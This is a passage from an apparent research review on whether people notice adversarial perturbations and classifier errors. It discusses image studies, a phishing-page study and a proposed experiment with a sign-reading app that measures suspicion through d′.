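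Norm bounds predict how often people notice a perturbation when everything else stays the same. In the bird survey, people noticed more perturbations as the bound rose. The bounds are unreliable for comparing different kinds of change, such as a faint grain over the whole picture and a new colour for one wall.

### Noticing a system's mistakes

Participants in these image studies judged pictures without seeing a classifier's answers, so their responses are evidence about whether people notice altered inputs, not errors. No experiment seems to test whether people notice an adversarial error profile, for example when one label appears on most images or when a class-selective attack causes errors on a single class.

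Redgrave and Czajka come closest to making a claim about it. They argue that people working alongside a classifier could identify the cause of most failures when the perturbation is 8 levels, even without training, and that smaller perturbations are more dangerous because the resulting mistakes would remain unexplained. Their survey supports the claim that people could see perturbations of that size. But an operator would first need a reason to open the image, and that reason would often be a wrong label. The survey doesn't show how many wrong labels it would take to make an operator look, or whether the operator would then suspect an attack.

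The phishing study comes closer to testing whether people notice a classifier's mistake. When a phishing page gets past a detector, the user receives no warning but could still catch the error by recognising the page as fake. Across two experiments with 470 people, Yuan and colleagues found that most of the pages altered to evade a detector deceived users about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. A person who sees the input therefore doesn't necessarily catch the classifier's error. But participants judged each page separately and weren't monitoring a detector over time, so the study provides no evidence about whether people notice repeated or class-specific errors.

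SCOOTER may be relevant to repeated errors. If seeing subtle fakes makes people doubt real photographs, seeing wrong labels might make them doubt correct ones. An attack could then damage trust in the classifier even if nobody worked out what was wrong. This is a guess by analogy, since a slightly odd photograph and a stop sign labelled "turn left" are different kinds of evidence.

A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult. Participants could use an invented sign-reading app that labels 20 pictures per session and always gets four wrong. The four wrong labels would all be "stop" in some sessions and all different in others, while a third set of sessions would contain only plausible mistakes, such as confusing left and right turns. Because the number of errors is the same, any difference in how often people become suspicious would come from the pattern. Sessions with ordinary, scattered errors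 would give the false-alarm rate. If people reported a problem in 60% of the "stop" sessions and 10% of the ordinary ones, d′ would be 1.53 for whole sessions, rather than for single images.

Before mentioning attacks, the researchers should ask participants what they noticed. They should then ask what participants thought had caused it, since many might report that the app kept returning "stop" but blame a bug.
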